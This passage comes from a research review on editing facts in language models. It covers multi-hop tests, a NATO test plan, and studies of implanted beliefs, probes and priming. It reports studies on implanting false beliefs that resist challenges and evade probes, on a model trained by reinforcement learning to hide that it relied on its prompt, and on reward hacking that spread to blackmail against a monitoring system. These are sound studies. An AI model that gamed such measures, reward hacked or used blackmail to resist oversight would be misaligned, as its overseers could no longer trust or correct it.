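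Before the edits, the same models correctly answered only 51% to 54% of the corresponding questions about their original facts, so that is the fair baseline for the 30%. Much of the shortfall from 100% therefore comes from a general difficulty with combining facts in a single pass, and fine-tuning adds to it.

The mixture of questions can hide this result. In Shi's test set for Qwen2.5-7B, drawn from the MQuAKE benchmark, the new fact supplied the answer in 241 of 300 cases, so fine-tuning reached 71% overall. RippleEdits showed the same split, with fine-tuned models answering 26% to 30% of the Compositionality I questions and 76% to 80% of the Compositionality II questions, though there were at most 40 Compositionality II questions per model.

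AlphaEdit had the opposite weakness. It correctly answered 46% to 53% of the questions in which the new fact was an intermediate step, but at most 12% of those in which only the second fact in the chain had changed. Its edit depends on the subject's name appearing in the question, and questions of the second kind leave the name out. In the NATO example, it might answer the capital question correctly but fail when the question describes the alliance without naming it.

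In 25% to 56% of their errors, the fine-tuned models gave the intermediate answer, such as "Latvia" when asked for a country's official language. Shi also applied a stricter rule that required the right answer in the first clause and rejected replies naming the intermediate or old answer. Under this rule, the fine-tuned models scored 11% to 21%, and the unedited models 30% to 37%.

Shi traces the failures to the hidden state at the end of phrases like "NATO's newest member", which still resembles the old answer in the layers that look up the next fact. The training method LEGIBLE pulls this state towards the one the original model forms when it reads the new name in a neutral sentence. It raised accuracy to between 62% and 71%. In the same tests, Dai and colleagues' method, which aligns a model's middle layers with its own later ones, reached only 11% to 25%. Dai and colleagues had trained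 many facts together, so the results may not conflict, but their method does not seem to help with single edits.

### Multi-step questions in ordinary chat

Most of these tests require the model to give its final answer immediately. Ye and colleagues instead asked edited models EVOKE's multi-hop questions as a user would, in the standard chat format and without asking for reasoning. For example, after an edit changed Spike Hughes's hometown from London to Philadelphia, they asked what famous food is associated with the city Hughes comes from, and the expected answer was cheesesteaks.

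A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 5, giving 5 if the reply clearly used the new fact to reach its conclusion and 0 if it relied on the old one. The table shows average scores, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Unedited | Fine-tuning | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 8.4 | 33.0 | 25.2 | 49.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 17.8 | 9.6 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
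| Mistral-7B | 5.0 | 16.6 | 21.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 49.6 | 43.0 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

The rows run from the least to the most capable model. Scores for ROME and MEMIT rise with capability, while those for fine-tuning fall and then recover. Most replies were either fully right or fully wrong. For ROME on Qwen3.5-9B, 56.7% received a 5 and 24.2% a 0, so the average score of 65.8 is not the percentage of correct answers. The judge's scores agreed well with human ratings of 100 replies (a correlation of 0.88).

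Written reasoning probably explains much of the success. The ROME-edited Qwen3.5-9B stated the intermediate fact before the final answer in 81.3% of its correct replies. The unedited model did this about as often, in 75% of its correct replies. A model that first writes "NATO's newest member is Sweden" then only has to answer a simple question about Sweden. Results from *EngramEdit* (2026), which stores edits in a separate memory, also suggest that written reasoning helps. With step-by-step prompts, its accuracy on MQuAKE was nearly three times that of the best competing editor. The paper attributes this to the fact that each written step can retrieve the updated fact.

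These results weaken the older view that edits do not generalise, which came partly from tests that gave the model no room to work out its answer. But the chat experiment changed the prompt format, the room for reasoning and the scoring method together, so it does not show how much each mattered. The judge also gave credit for using the new fact, which the model could do without reaching a different conclusion. In one published example, the edit replaced English with German, and the question asked for the language family. The model answered "Germanic", which is correct for both languages.

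The older conclusion about fine-tuning mostly holds. On Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning scored 17.8 against ROME's 55.0, and its replies were often less fluent. On the same questions in the usual completion format, the fine-tuned model rated the new fact's object above the correct final answer in 71% of cases, for example preferring "Philadelphia" where the answer should be a food. This is the same overly broad answer as before, and giving the model room to reason does not remove it. However, Ye and colleagues trained only on text describing the edited fact, so their result is little evidence about fine-tuning on varied documents and protected facts. Even this narrow fine-tuning scored 49.6 on Qwen3.5-9B, which shows that it can support some reasoning in a capable model.

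### A test plan for the NATO edit

The editor should first run every test question on the unedited model and save the replies. A multi-step question is useful only if the model already knows the other fact that the question depends on. Facts that the edit should leave unchanged are useful as tests only if the model gave stable answers about them before training. The set below shows one workable size.

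| Group | Questions | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out paraphrases | 100 | Which country joined NATO most recently? | Sweden |
| Aliases | 20 | Which country is the newest member of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization? | Sweden |
| Reversed questions | 20 | Which military alliance has Sweden as its newest member? | NATO |
| New fact as an intermediate step | 30 | What is the capital of NATO's newest member? | Stockholm |
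| New fact as the answer | 20 | Which country last joined the alliance that the 1949 Washington Treaty created? | Sweden |
| Yes-or-no questions, in pairs | 20 | Is Finland the newest member of NATO? | No |
| Past facts | 20 | Which member was the newest at the end of 2023? | Finland |
| Other facts about NATO | 50 | In which city does NATO have its headquarters? | Brussels |
| Newest members of other bodies | 50 | Which country is the newest member of the European Union? | Croatia |

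Questions about consequences should have different answers for Finland and Sweden, so the editor can ask about the capital, the currency or the head of state, but not the continent. The editor should use the ordinary chat format and let the model write and end its own reply. Each multi-step question is worth asking twice, once with an instruction to give only the answer and once without. Marking each reply as the new answer, the old answer, a refusal or something else is more informative than marking it right or wrong. The editor needs a separate test for whether the model keeps its answer when a user disputes it.

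#### How much a score can tell

Suppose the editor tries only 20 paraphrases and the model answers 18 correctly. The score is 90%, but another 20 wordings might have given a different result. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for this uncertainty, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed share of correct answers, *n* is the number of questions and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 20, the interval runs from about 70% to 97%, so the model might fail on anywhere from about 3% to 30% of other wordings. Even 20 correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a true rate of 84%. With 90 correct out of 100, the interval narrows to about 83% to 94%.

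The formula treats the questions as independent draws from the wordings that users will choose. Twenty slight variations on "Which country joined NATO last?" contain less information than twenty different questions, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. Collecting questions from several people, or generating them with a different model from the one that wrote the training text, reduces this problem.

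A small test is also a poor way to choose between two training runs. If one run answers 18 of 20 questions correctly and another answers 15 of the same 20, the runs may differ on only three questions. When two equally good runs differ on three questions, the same run gets all three right a quarter of the time.

#### Acting on the results

The editor can use the combination of scores to decide what to change. If the paraphrases succeed but "Sweden" also appears in wrong answers, the editor can choose new protected facts that match the errors, whether those concern NATO or the newest members of other organisations. If the model accepts both Finland and Sweden in the yes-or-no questions, it needs training text stating that Sweden replaced Finland as the newest member. If it can name Stockholm only after writing "Sweden", the correction may be good enough for a chat assistant, but not for a program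 that asks for one-word answers.

Each time the editor changes the training in response to a failed question, that question becomes a less independent test, even if it never enters the training text. The editor should therefore set aside about half of the questions in each group at the start and use them only once, on the model that will be deployed.

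## Judging whether the model's belief has changed

An edited model can answer every question in the test plan correctly and still go back to its old answer, "Finland", when a user asks, "Are you sure?" It might also name Sweden in a quiz but leave it out when writing a program that lists NATO's members. Researchers usually ask whether such a model believes the correction, but people use "belief" in at least three senses when they talk about language models.

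### What belief could mean for a model

On one view, a belief is a stable pattern of behavior. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that a system has a belief if treating it as a believer reliably predicts what it does. Sutradhar and Roger similarly write that a model believes a fact if it behaves as if it does. Anyone can test this by observing the model's behavior, and people apply much the same standard to each other. However, a model told to play along with a claim will also behave like a believer in many tests. A defender of this view can reply that a model that is pretending will eventually behave differently from one that believes the claim, so the tests need to be varied.

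On a second view, a belief is something inside the model. The argument for looking there is that a liar and an honest speaker can say the same sentence. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), ask for an internal representation that is accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects, and that the model uses to produce its answers. The condition about use is the hardest to check, because a researcher can find a pattern in the hidden states that tends to accompany true statements without knowing whether the model relies on it.

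A model may also have only a loose set of tendencies, with no single belief behind them. Paul Churchland argued in *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989) that even human brains may contain nothing like the beliefs we put into sentences in everyday speech. Hase and colleagues raised a more specific reason to doubt that a language model has single beliefs, which is that a model trained on text by many authors may imitate different ones in different contexts. If so, the editor can only ask in which situations the model acts on the fact that Sweden is NATO's newest member.

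Slocum and colleagues measure belief depth without choosing between these views. Belief depth is the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from the model's original training. They test the model's use of the fact in other tasks, its responses to challenges, and its hidden states. The same fact can score well on one test and badly on another.

### How Slocum and colleagues compared three methods

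The researchers implanted 24 claims in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one at a time. Nine were egregious falsehoods, and there were five in each of the other grades: subtle technical falsehoods, events before the end of the training text and events after it. They compared three methods:

- **Prompting:** Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) that presented the claim as convincingly as possible, and the researchers kept the most effective one.
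- **AlphaEdit:** they split the background account of each claim into single sentences and rewrote each as a subject, an old answer and a new answer.
- **SDF:** they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents per claim, mixed with ordinary web pages.

Claude 4 Sonnet then judged whether each reply fitted the false account or the true one. The researchers dropped ambiguous replies, which can make the score higher than the share of all replies that use the false claim. If 30 replies fit the false account, 10 fit the true one and 60 fit neither, the score is 30 out of 40, or 75%, though only 30% of all replies used the claim.

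The judge's instructions also differed between the two tests, so their scores are not directly comparable. For practical tasks, the judge had to call a reply ambiguous when in doubt. For questions about consequences, it normally counted a reply that didn't mention the false claim as agreeing with the true account.

### Whether the model uses the fact in other tasks

One false claim was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when 350°F is normal. The researchers tested it with three kinds of question that did not ask for the temperature directly:

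- a practical task, such as writing code for a smart oven;
- a question about consequences, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery needs;
- a rough estimate, such as a bakery's equipment budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out.

With both prompting and SDF, the models applied most of the claims in all three tests, though they used egregious claims less in practical tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed. The SDF result is more impressive because the practical tasks look very different from the training documents. The inverse cube law of gravity even affected one model's estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars.

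The SDF models also gave answers consistent with the claims as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English, although all the synthetic documents were in English. Adding as many as ten distracting clauses to a question made no difference. Both results suggest that the training did more than tie an answer to particular English words.

The published replies give some idea of what the judge counted as use. Another false claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices that follow the Fibonacci sequence. The researchers asked three versions of the model to estimate the tuition revenue of graduate programs that combine psychology and finance. The SDF model cited the invented research and estimated $66 million. The AlphaEdit model did not mention the claim and estimated $23.4 million. The prompted model cited the research but estimated $23 million, so the claim apparently had little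 effect on its result.

In another task about the same claim, the question gave away much of the answer because it described traders who seemed to cluster their orders around certain percentages. These are single examples, but they suggest that the tests partly measure how readily a model mentions a claim, and narrow fine-tuning increases that anyway.

### Whether the fact survives a challenge

Prompting and SDF gave similar results until the researchers challenged the models with a system prompt that told the model to distrust its training, a request to find the falsehood in a text, and a four-turn debate with another model. The models kept most SDF claims through all three tests, but often abandoned prompted claims in at least one.

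One false claim was that Kansas voters approved an amendment in August 2022 that removed protection for abortion rights from the state constitution. In fact, 59% of them rejected it. The researchers told each model that its developers had just fine-tuned it on something false, and to answer from common sense and first principles. The SDF model still wrote that the amendment had passed, by 52% to 48%. The prompted model and the AlphaEdit model wrote that voters had defeated it.

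In the debate about the same vote, the SDF model defended its answer with details from the documents, such as high turnout in rural counties. The prompted model ended by apologising for a story that didn't make sense. SDF models often tried to persuade their opponent instead.

The results for the inverse cube law were more mixed. The SDF model used the law to solve physics problems, but when shown a text stating it and asked what was wrong, the model correctly identified the law as false. This behaviour is hard to describe as either belief or disbelief, and fits best with the view that the model has a set of separate tendencies. Asking models to criticise their own earlier replies reduced their support for egregious claims far more than for plausible ones. Telling them that a different model had written the reply sometimes reduced their support further.

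#### Pretence and outside evidence

To find out whether SDF models were only pretending to believe a claim, Slocum and colleagues told an unedited model to pretend that a claim was true. It pretended well when asked direct questions, so answers to those questions alone are not enough to distinguish belief from pretence. It pretended poorly when the researchers also told it to examine its reasoning.

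They then wrote scenarios in which the false answer would cause real harm. The pretending model gave up subtle falsehoods and false past events much more often than the SDF model did. This is some of the best evidence that SDF produces more than role-play, though it assumes that a model will drop a pretence to avoid harm, which models do not always do.

The SDF models responded much more to outside evidence than to argument. They often abandoned the false claim when a simulated web search returned the true account. But an unedited model also often accepted the false account when the search returned it, despite having learned the truth in its original training. Deferring to search results is therefore a general tendency of these models and is only weak evidence of how well they had learned a particular fact.

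#### Longer reasoning and larger models

A model might also reject an implanted claim if it reasoned for longer. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers. They asked it to think in up to 30 steps, to analyse the question in more depth, or to imagine spending up to a full working day on it. They also tried forcing it to write a set number of tokens. None of these methods consistently weakened the model's belief in the claims, and it changed its position during its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer.

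The researchers stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning because the model had begun to repeat itself. That is short by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about models that can reason for hours. The researchers also suggest that developers had not trained these models to question what they had learned. Across models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger ones held the false claims at least as firmly as smaller ones.

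#### Documents labelled as false

In one variation, every training document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened the model's belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the others. When the researchers asked the model about such documents, it easily identified them as untrustworthy. Either it did not apply this ability during training, or applying it made no difference.

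The only instruction that fully prevented the model from believing a claim was to pretend that the claim was true. The researchers included this instruction in the training conversations and removed it for the test. They suggest that the model learned the claim as part of a role. It seems that a model can believe a claim firmly without having judged the evidence for it, so the firmness of its belief doesn't show whether the editor gave it a true fact.

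### What linear probes can detect

A linear probe classifies a statement from its hidden state *h* by calculating

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

Training the probe sets the list of weights *w* and the number *b* so that the probability is high for true statements and low for false ones. Slocum and colleagues used two kinds of probe to test whether their models represented implanted falsehoods as true. If a probe often classifies these falsehoods as true, that is evidence that the implant worked.

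The standard probes, which take hidden states from layer 35 of the edited model as input, were trained on 200 statements about ordinary subjects, such as whether a named airline is a company or a plant. The probe then classified both answers to multiple-choice questions about the implanted claim. A question counted as a success for the implant only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the original answer as false.

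On this test, most claims implanted with SDF or prompting looked true, except the most egregious. The prompting result is a reason to doubt the test, since prompted models often stopped asserting the same claims when challenged. The probes were also less reliable outside the multiple-choice format. In ordinary conversations, the false claims scored high even in the unedited model.

#### Looking for any difference

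A standard probe could miss some other difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge. To look for one, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in Llama 3.1 8B and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained an "adversarial" probe on true and false statements about 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on statements about the remaining one, repeating this for each fact. The probe's training data included other implanted falsehoods labelled as false, so it could learn whatever set them apart.

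The adversarial probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but they failed on every SDF claim about events after the training text ended and on three of the five SDF claims about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the model represented these claims in a way that no linear probe could distinguish from real knowledge. This conclusion is a little too strong, because a probe trained on the other subjects would miss a difference specific to one claim.

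The claims that the probes did identify are harder to interpret, because a model can represent two statements differently and still treat both as true. Suppose a hidden state has only two entries, one for truth and one for surprise, and the probe classifies a statement as true when its score is positive.

| Statement | Truth | Surprise | Standard probe: truth | Adversarial probe: truth − 2 × surprise |
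|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known truth | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Known falsehood | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Implanted falsehood | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The adversarial probe perfectly separates the implanted falsehood from the known truth, although the two have the same truth value in the model. It does this by detecting that the implanted claim is surprising. Including implanted true facts in the probe's training limits this kind of shortcut, because a probe that rejected everything learned from synthetic documents would misclassify those facts. When the researchers left these facts out, the probe caught more of the false claims about past events.

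Slocum and colleagues found signs of this problem when they broke an adversarial probe down into interpretable features. Some features responded to false statements and conspiracy theories, as one would expect. Others responded to what is normal or conventional, and the synthetic documents did use words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages do. But one feature responded to hypothetical scenarios, such as a snail crawling around the moon. If the model represents an implanted claim as something like a hypothetical, that would be evidence that it doesn't believe the claim.

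### Belief rate and the Jacobian lens

Slocum and colleagues trained a separate model for most of their SDF tests. Sutradhar and Roger wanted a single model that would accept any claim placed in a marked part of its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many false facts, with each fact in the prompt before its document. They then tested the model on new facts.

The main measure is the belief rate, the share of replies that act on the claim without naming the prompt as its source. A reply that starts with "the provided facts state" counts as a failure, even if the phrase appears only in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

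The condition about naming the source can matter a lot. After similar training, the larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on the claim in about 90% of its replies, but 20% or fewer of its replies did so without mentioning the prompt. A judge that checked only for agreement with the claim would have missed this difference.

#### Looking for signs of disbelief

Behavior cannot fully distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that has learned to go along with whatever the prompt contains. Sutradhar and Roger therefore also used the Jacobian lens, a tool from Anthropic that translates a middle layer's hidden state into words. The lens uses a matrix *J*, which estimates how a small change in the hidden state at that layer would change the final hidden state:

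token scores = output step(*J* × hidden state)

The output step is the one the model uses to turn its final hidden state into logits. The researchers counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were words for falsehood or error, such as "false", "mistaken" and their Chinese equivalents. The table gives the average count over layers 16 to 28, just after the model had read the claim.

| Model | Claim in the prompt | Falsity words in the top ten |
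|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| SDF on one fact | The false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF on one fact | False facts used to train other models | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept facts from the prompt | False | 0.013 |
| Trained to accept facts from the prompt | True | 0.010 |

After SDF, each model still registered other false claims as false, but no longer the one it had been trained on, as one would expect if it had accepted that claim. The model trained to accept facts from its prompt showed almost no sign of doubt about any claim in the marked part of the prompt.

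A low count of falsity words might also mean that a model has stopped checking claims for truth. When the researchers put false statements in the system prompt without the marker, the original model averaged 1.74 falsity words, and the models trained on marked facts averaged 0.31 to 0.34. Training on marked facts had therefore made the models less sensitive to falsehoods in the system prompt generally. Another possible explanation was that fine-tuning had changed the hidden states so much that the lens no longer worked, but the researchers ruled this out by fitting a new lens to each model and getting the same results.

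They also checked whether the counts predicted behavior. When the user disputed the claim twice, the original model held to it 0.6% of the time, compared with 47% after training on documents. But the trained model was no more likely to give up claims with more falsity words (a correlation of 0.03). So the lens distinguished between models better than between claims in the same model.

#### When training targets the measure

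Sutradhar and Roger then tried to raise the belief rate directly with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for replies that meet some standard. The model received a reward of 1 if it acted on the claim and never named the prompt as the source, and 0 otherwise. On some tests, this training brought its belief rate close to that of models trained with SDF on a single claim.

The researchers warn that this success makes the belief rate harder to trust, because the model could have learned not to mention the prompt without changing how it treats the claim. Some of their failed runs clearly went wrong in similar ways. One early reward gave credit for indirect references to the prompt. The model then acted on the claim 95% of the time, but when the question was direct, 78% to 93% of those replies cited the prompt. In another run, the model learned to write almost no reasoning and scored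 100%.

The lens readings are useful because the reward did not depend on them, and they stayed low after reinforcement learning. In this version of the model, claims with more falsity words were less likely to survive a dispute (a correlation of −0.37), which gives some support to the lens as a measure of doubt.

The same problem can arise with the NATO correction. If the editor adds a hundred training conversations in which a user insists on Finland and the model keeps answering Sweden, the model will probably pass a test that uses similar conversations. It may have learned only to answer Sweden when a user argues for Finland, so the editor needs a different kind of test, such as a practical task, to judge the result.

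### When a belief should affect later training

If a model has really adopted a belief, the belief might also affect what it learns next. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested this with the belief that reward hacking is acceptable. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in a test to earn a high score without doing the task. Earlier research found that models that learn to reward hack can start to misbehave in unrelated situations, for example by deceiving users. Telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable largely prevents this spread. Jose and Stastny asked whether a model that had already learned from documents that reward hacking is acceptable would be protected in the same way.

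They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents (200 million tokens) that described reward hacking as a way to help developers find and fix flaws. This was about ten times as much text as Slocum and colleagues used for each claim. The fine-tuned model passed tests of belief adapted from those of Slocum and colleagues. It described reward hacking favourably when answering direct questions, in related tasks and in debates, and it approved of its own hacks more than the original model did.

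The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that cheating was the easiest way to pass. They averaged each model's scores on ten measures of misbehavior. The averages were 0.37 to 0.55 for runs that began with SDF and 0.25 to 0.36 for runs without it, so the documents had apparently made the cheating spread further into other misbehavior. When the researchers stated in the training prompt that reward hacking was acceptable, models without SDF scored about as low as models that never learned to cheat.

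Part of this gap existed before the reinforcement learning. The score on one measure, which tests whether a model will use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, rose from about 0 to 0.9 after SDF alone. Excluding that measure, learning to cheat raised the SDF model's average from 0.298 to 0.432 and the ordinary model's from 0.265 to 0.298. The SDF model's average still rose more, though the two models' scores are closer.

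SDF did have the intended effect in a second experiment. A model was trained on about 19,000 documents saying that models which hack rewards also tend to judge actions by their results. After it learned to cheat, it used that kind of moral reasoning much more often, while an ordinary model that learned to cheat did not. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF, at this scale, can create a new association but has unpredictable effects when it has to override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character.

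The first model may still have held the belief. A permission in the prompt is present every time the model cheats, and a belief learned earlier may not have the same effect. Jose and Stastny also suspect that the documents strengthened the link between reward hacking and misbehavior, which could outweigh the documents' reassuring message. They tested only one model in one training environment, but the result shows that a model can pass a wide range of belief tests and still respond to later training in a way that nobody would have predicted from those tests.

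The implanted belief was a judgement about what is acceptable, unlike the date a country joined an alliance. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* also found limited effects for contentious subjects. Synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the tone of a model's answers to direct questions, but not its behavior in practical tasks. Fine-tuning on conversations that stated political opinions did affect a practical task. Slocum and colleagues found that models readily used implanted claims in such tasks, but most of those claims were about plain facts or events.

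### What this implies for training on a single sentence

None of these studies tested belief in a model fine-tuned on one repeated sentence, so the favourable results for SDF do not carry over to the simplest version of the NATO edit. Two comparisons by Slocum and colleagues come closest to testing this.

A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the background account matched one trained on varied documents only when asked direct questions. Those paraphrases still covered several paragraphs of detail. A single sentence contains much less, so it would be surprising if training on one led a model to use the fact beyond direct questions.

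The other method compared was AlphaEdit, which was given one-sentence statements. The edited models seldom used the claims in other tasks and dropped them under pressure, and adding more rewordings of each statement did not reliably help. However, AlphaEdit suits short facts with one-word answers, and many of these claims were long and complicated, such as the exact margin of a vote. It might do better with answers such as "NATO", "Finland" and "Sweden". AlphaEdit also calculates its weight change instead of taking gradient steps, so its failures are only indirect evidence about what happens when a model is trained on a sentence.

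Another reason to expect a single-sentence correction to be fragile is that it supplies no supporting details. When another model challenged the SDF models, their replies supported the claims with dates, names and causes from the documents. Training only on "The newest member of NATO is Sweden" gives a model no such details to cite, while its earlier training data contains plenty about Finland's accession. The model may keep its answer when challenged anyway, but an editor who has only seen it complete the sentence correctly has no grounds for saying that it believes the fact.

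### What can be inferred for a true correction

Most of the evidence concerns falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues also implanted 20 true facts with SDF, but only as controls for the probes, which generally classified them as true. They did not report whether models used these facts in other tasks or defended them in debates.

At least two of the supposedly false claims about recent events, as the paper lists them, also seem to largely match what happened. They concern the detention of Istanbul's mayor in March 2025 and the attacks on two Minnesota legislators that June. This matters little for comparing the methods, but it is another reason to treat the scores for recent events with care, besides the claims' plausibility to the unedited model.

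A true correction should usually be easier to maintain than a comparable falsehood, because it fits with other facts. A model that looks up Sweden's accession to NATO will find sources that support the correction, whereas reliable sources would contradict a false claim. The correction is also plausible and recent, like the claims that SDF implanted most successfully, so training on varied documents would probably make it behave much like ordinary knowledge.

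This advantage has limits. If thousands of documents repeated a wrong date for some event, the right date might be as hard to implant as a subtle falsehood. A corrected model can also go wrong when it reads old sources, such as an article from May 2023 that describes Finland as NATO's newest member.

Probes need care for the same reason. "The newest member of NATO is Finland" was true in 2023, and a probe trained on facts that do not change may give an unclear result for it. An editor using a probe should put a date in the statement. For a single correction, tests of behavior are simpler and more informative than probes. The table adapts the tests used by Slocum and colleagues to the NATO edit.

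| Test | Example | Sign of a shallow correction |
|---|---|---|
| Practical task | Write a program that displays the flags of all NATO members. | Sweden's flag is missing |
| Consequence | Which countries on the Baltic Sea are outside NATO? | The answer includes Sweden as well as Russia |
| Rough estimate | How many people live in the Nordic members of NATO? | About 18 million instead of 28 million |
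| Simple doubt | Are you sure? I thought it was Finland. | The model switches to Finland |
| Critique | Is anything wrong in this text? "NATO's newest member, Sweden, joined in March 2024." | The model calls the statement false |
| Old evidence | An article from May 2023 calls Finland the newest member. | The model switches to Finland without noticing the date |
| New evidence | A reliable report says that a 33rd country has joined. | The model still insists on Sweden |

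The last test matters because a model should only sometimes hold on to its answer. Slocum and colleagues counted it as a success when a model kept asserting a falsehood despite good arguments against it. After a correction meant for everyday use, the model should keep its answer if a user merely expresses doubt, but change it if given reliable new information.

The editor also needs a baseline, such as the model's results on a similar fact from its original training, like Croatia being the newest member of the European Union. Suppose the model stops answering "Sweden" in 30% of conversations after a user expresses doubt. If it stops answering "Croatia" just as often, the problem is that it changes its answers too easily in general, and more training on NATO will not fix that. If it stops answering "Croatia" in only 5%, the correction is less stable than facts from the original training. The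 editor can also run the tests on the unedited model with the correction in its prompt, to see what the fine-tuning has added.

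## Damage to other answers, and whether the correction lasts

A model can consistently answer "Sweden" and still be worse than before the edit. Training may have changed its answers on subjects the editor didn't think to test, and the next round of training may remove the correction. An editor should check for both problems before putting the model to use.

### A new word in unrelated answers

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, measured how far the effects of training on a single text spread. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to produce 1,320 short texts around 12 keywords, three each for colours, places, jobs and foods. Each keyword had ten texts in each of 11 styles, which ranged from plain facts to fantasy, deliberate falsehoods and shuffled words. The researchers trained PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models on one text at a time. For 20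 to 40 steps in a row, the text replaced one of the eight examples in each batch of ordinary training data.

One text about hurricanes ended by linking joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model also gave vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. Sun and colleagues call this priming, a term from psychology, and measure it with prompts that share the keyword's theme but have no connection to the text:

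priming score = average over prompts of P(keyword after training) / P(keyword before training)

A score of 1 means no change. Because the score is a ratio, a high value does not always mean wrong answers. If the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, the score is 100, but the model would still write the word only once in a thousand replies. But in some cases the keyword replaced an answer the model had given with high confidence. Priming was much weaker, though still present, when the prompts concerned a different theme, such as jobs instead of colours. The NATO correction is therefore most likely to show up in other answers that name a country.

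Of the eight properties the researchers measured in each text before training, the best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave to the keyword at its place in the text. Keywords with a probability below about 0.001 caused priming, while more probable ones caused very little. This held in all three model families. When the text appeared only once every 20 steps, three appearances were enough to produce the pattern.

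A correction is most needed when the model gives the right answer almost no probability, but those corrections also spread most to prompts they should not affect. The toy model with two answers suggests one reason. Raising an answer's probability from 5% to 95% increases its log-odds by 5.9, while raising it from 0.001% to 95% increases them by 14.5. For an unrelated prompt with a cosine of 0.3, the first change multiplies the odds of the new answer by about 6, and the second by about 76.

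If that were the whole explanation, priming would increase with memorisation. It did in PaLM 2 over the first five training steps, but not in Llama or Gemma. Sun and colleagues say they still don't understand the mechanism.

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove that some spread is unavoidable under certain conditions. For training with squared error on a few examples, they show that

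average squared change in other outputs ≥ constant × (overlap × initial error / sensitivity)²

The overlap measures how strongly the weight changes that fit the new examples also affect the outputs for other inputs. The sensitivity is the largest effect that a small weight change can have on the trained outputs. A larger initial error therefore forces a larger minimum change in the other outputs, and keeping the weights close to their original values does not remove this minimum. The guaranteed minimum shrinks as the number of training examples grows. The researchers tested the result on linear and simple non-linear models, not on language models.

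The NATO correction should be fairly safe by Sun's measure. If the unedited model gives "Sweden" a probability of 5%, that is 50 times the threshold. But the threshold comes from brief training on a single text, whereas the training set proposed for the NATO edit mentions Sweden in thousands of texts.

### Two ways to reduce priming

Sun and colleagues' first remedy is to rewrite the text so that the keyword is less surprising when it appears. One of their texts claimed that a ripe banana is vermilion. The "stepping-stone" version describes the banana as a bright red-orange before naming the colour. For each keyword, they rewrote the four texts that caused the most priming, 48 in all. Priming fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts. In PaLM 2, this worked better than plain rewording or adding the claim's consequences.

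For the NATO edit, a stepping-stone text might say that the alliance's other recent Nordic applicant, the kingdom governed from Stockholm, joined in March 2024, and then name Sweden. But the model could learn to predict "Sweden" from "Stockholm", a clue that users' questions will not contain, just as Allen-Zhu and Li's models learned to predict an employer from the other details in a biography. Stepping-stone texts are therefore better used alongside short questions than in place of them.

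The second remedy is to undo the largest 8% of the weight changes after training and keep the rest. In PaLM 2 this cut priming by a median of 96%, while the model still completed the trained text and predicted ordinary Wikipedia text as well as before. Results in Gemma and Llama were similar. Undoing only the largest 4% had a mild effect.

Sun and colleagues found this by accident and cannot explain it. They had expected the largest changes to matter most, and keeping only the top 15% did preserve what the model had learned, but it also preserved the priming. Completing the trained text is the easiest test of a correction, and the same cancellation might remove the useful spread to paraphrases along with the harmful spread, so anyone who tries it should repeat the paraphrase test afterwards.

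### Losing old facts while learning new ones

In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues reported in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that models fine-tuned on unfamiliar facts began to give wrong answers to questions they had previously answered correctly. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes research that found the problem grows with the share of new facts in the training data. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists controlled studies that found the same problem in long answers and with ordinary instruction data.

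Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect and looked for its cause. They asked a model each question several times with different worked examples in the prompt. A fact counted as known if the model always answered correctly and as unknown if it never did. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on known facts that were not in the training set.

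| Weights trained | Training facts | New facts learned | Other known facts still correct |
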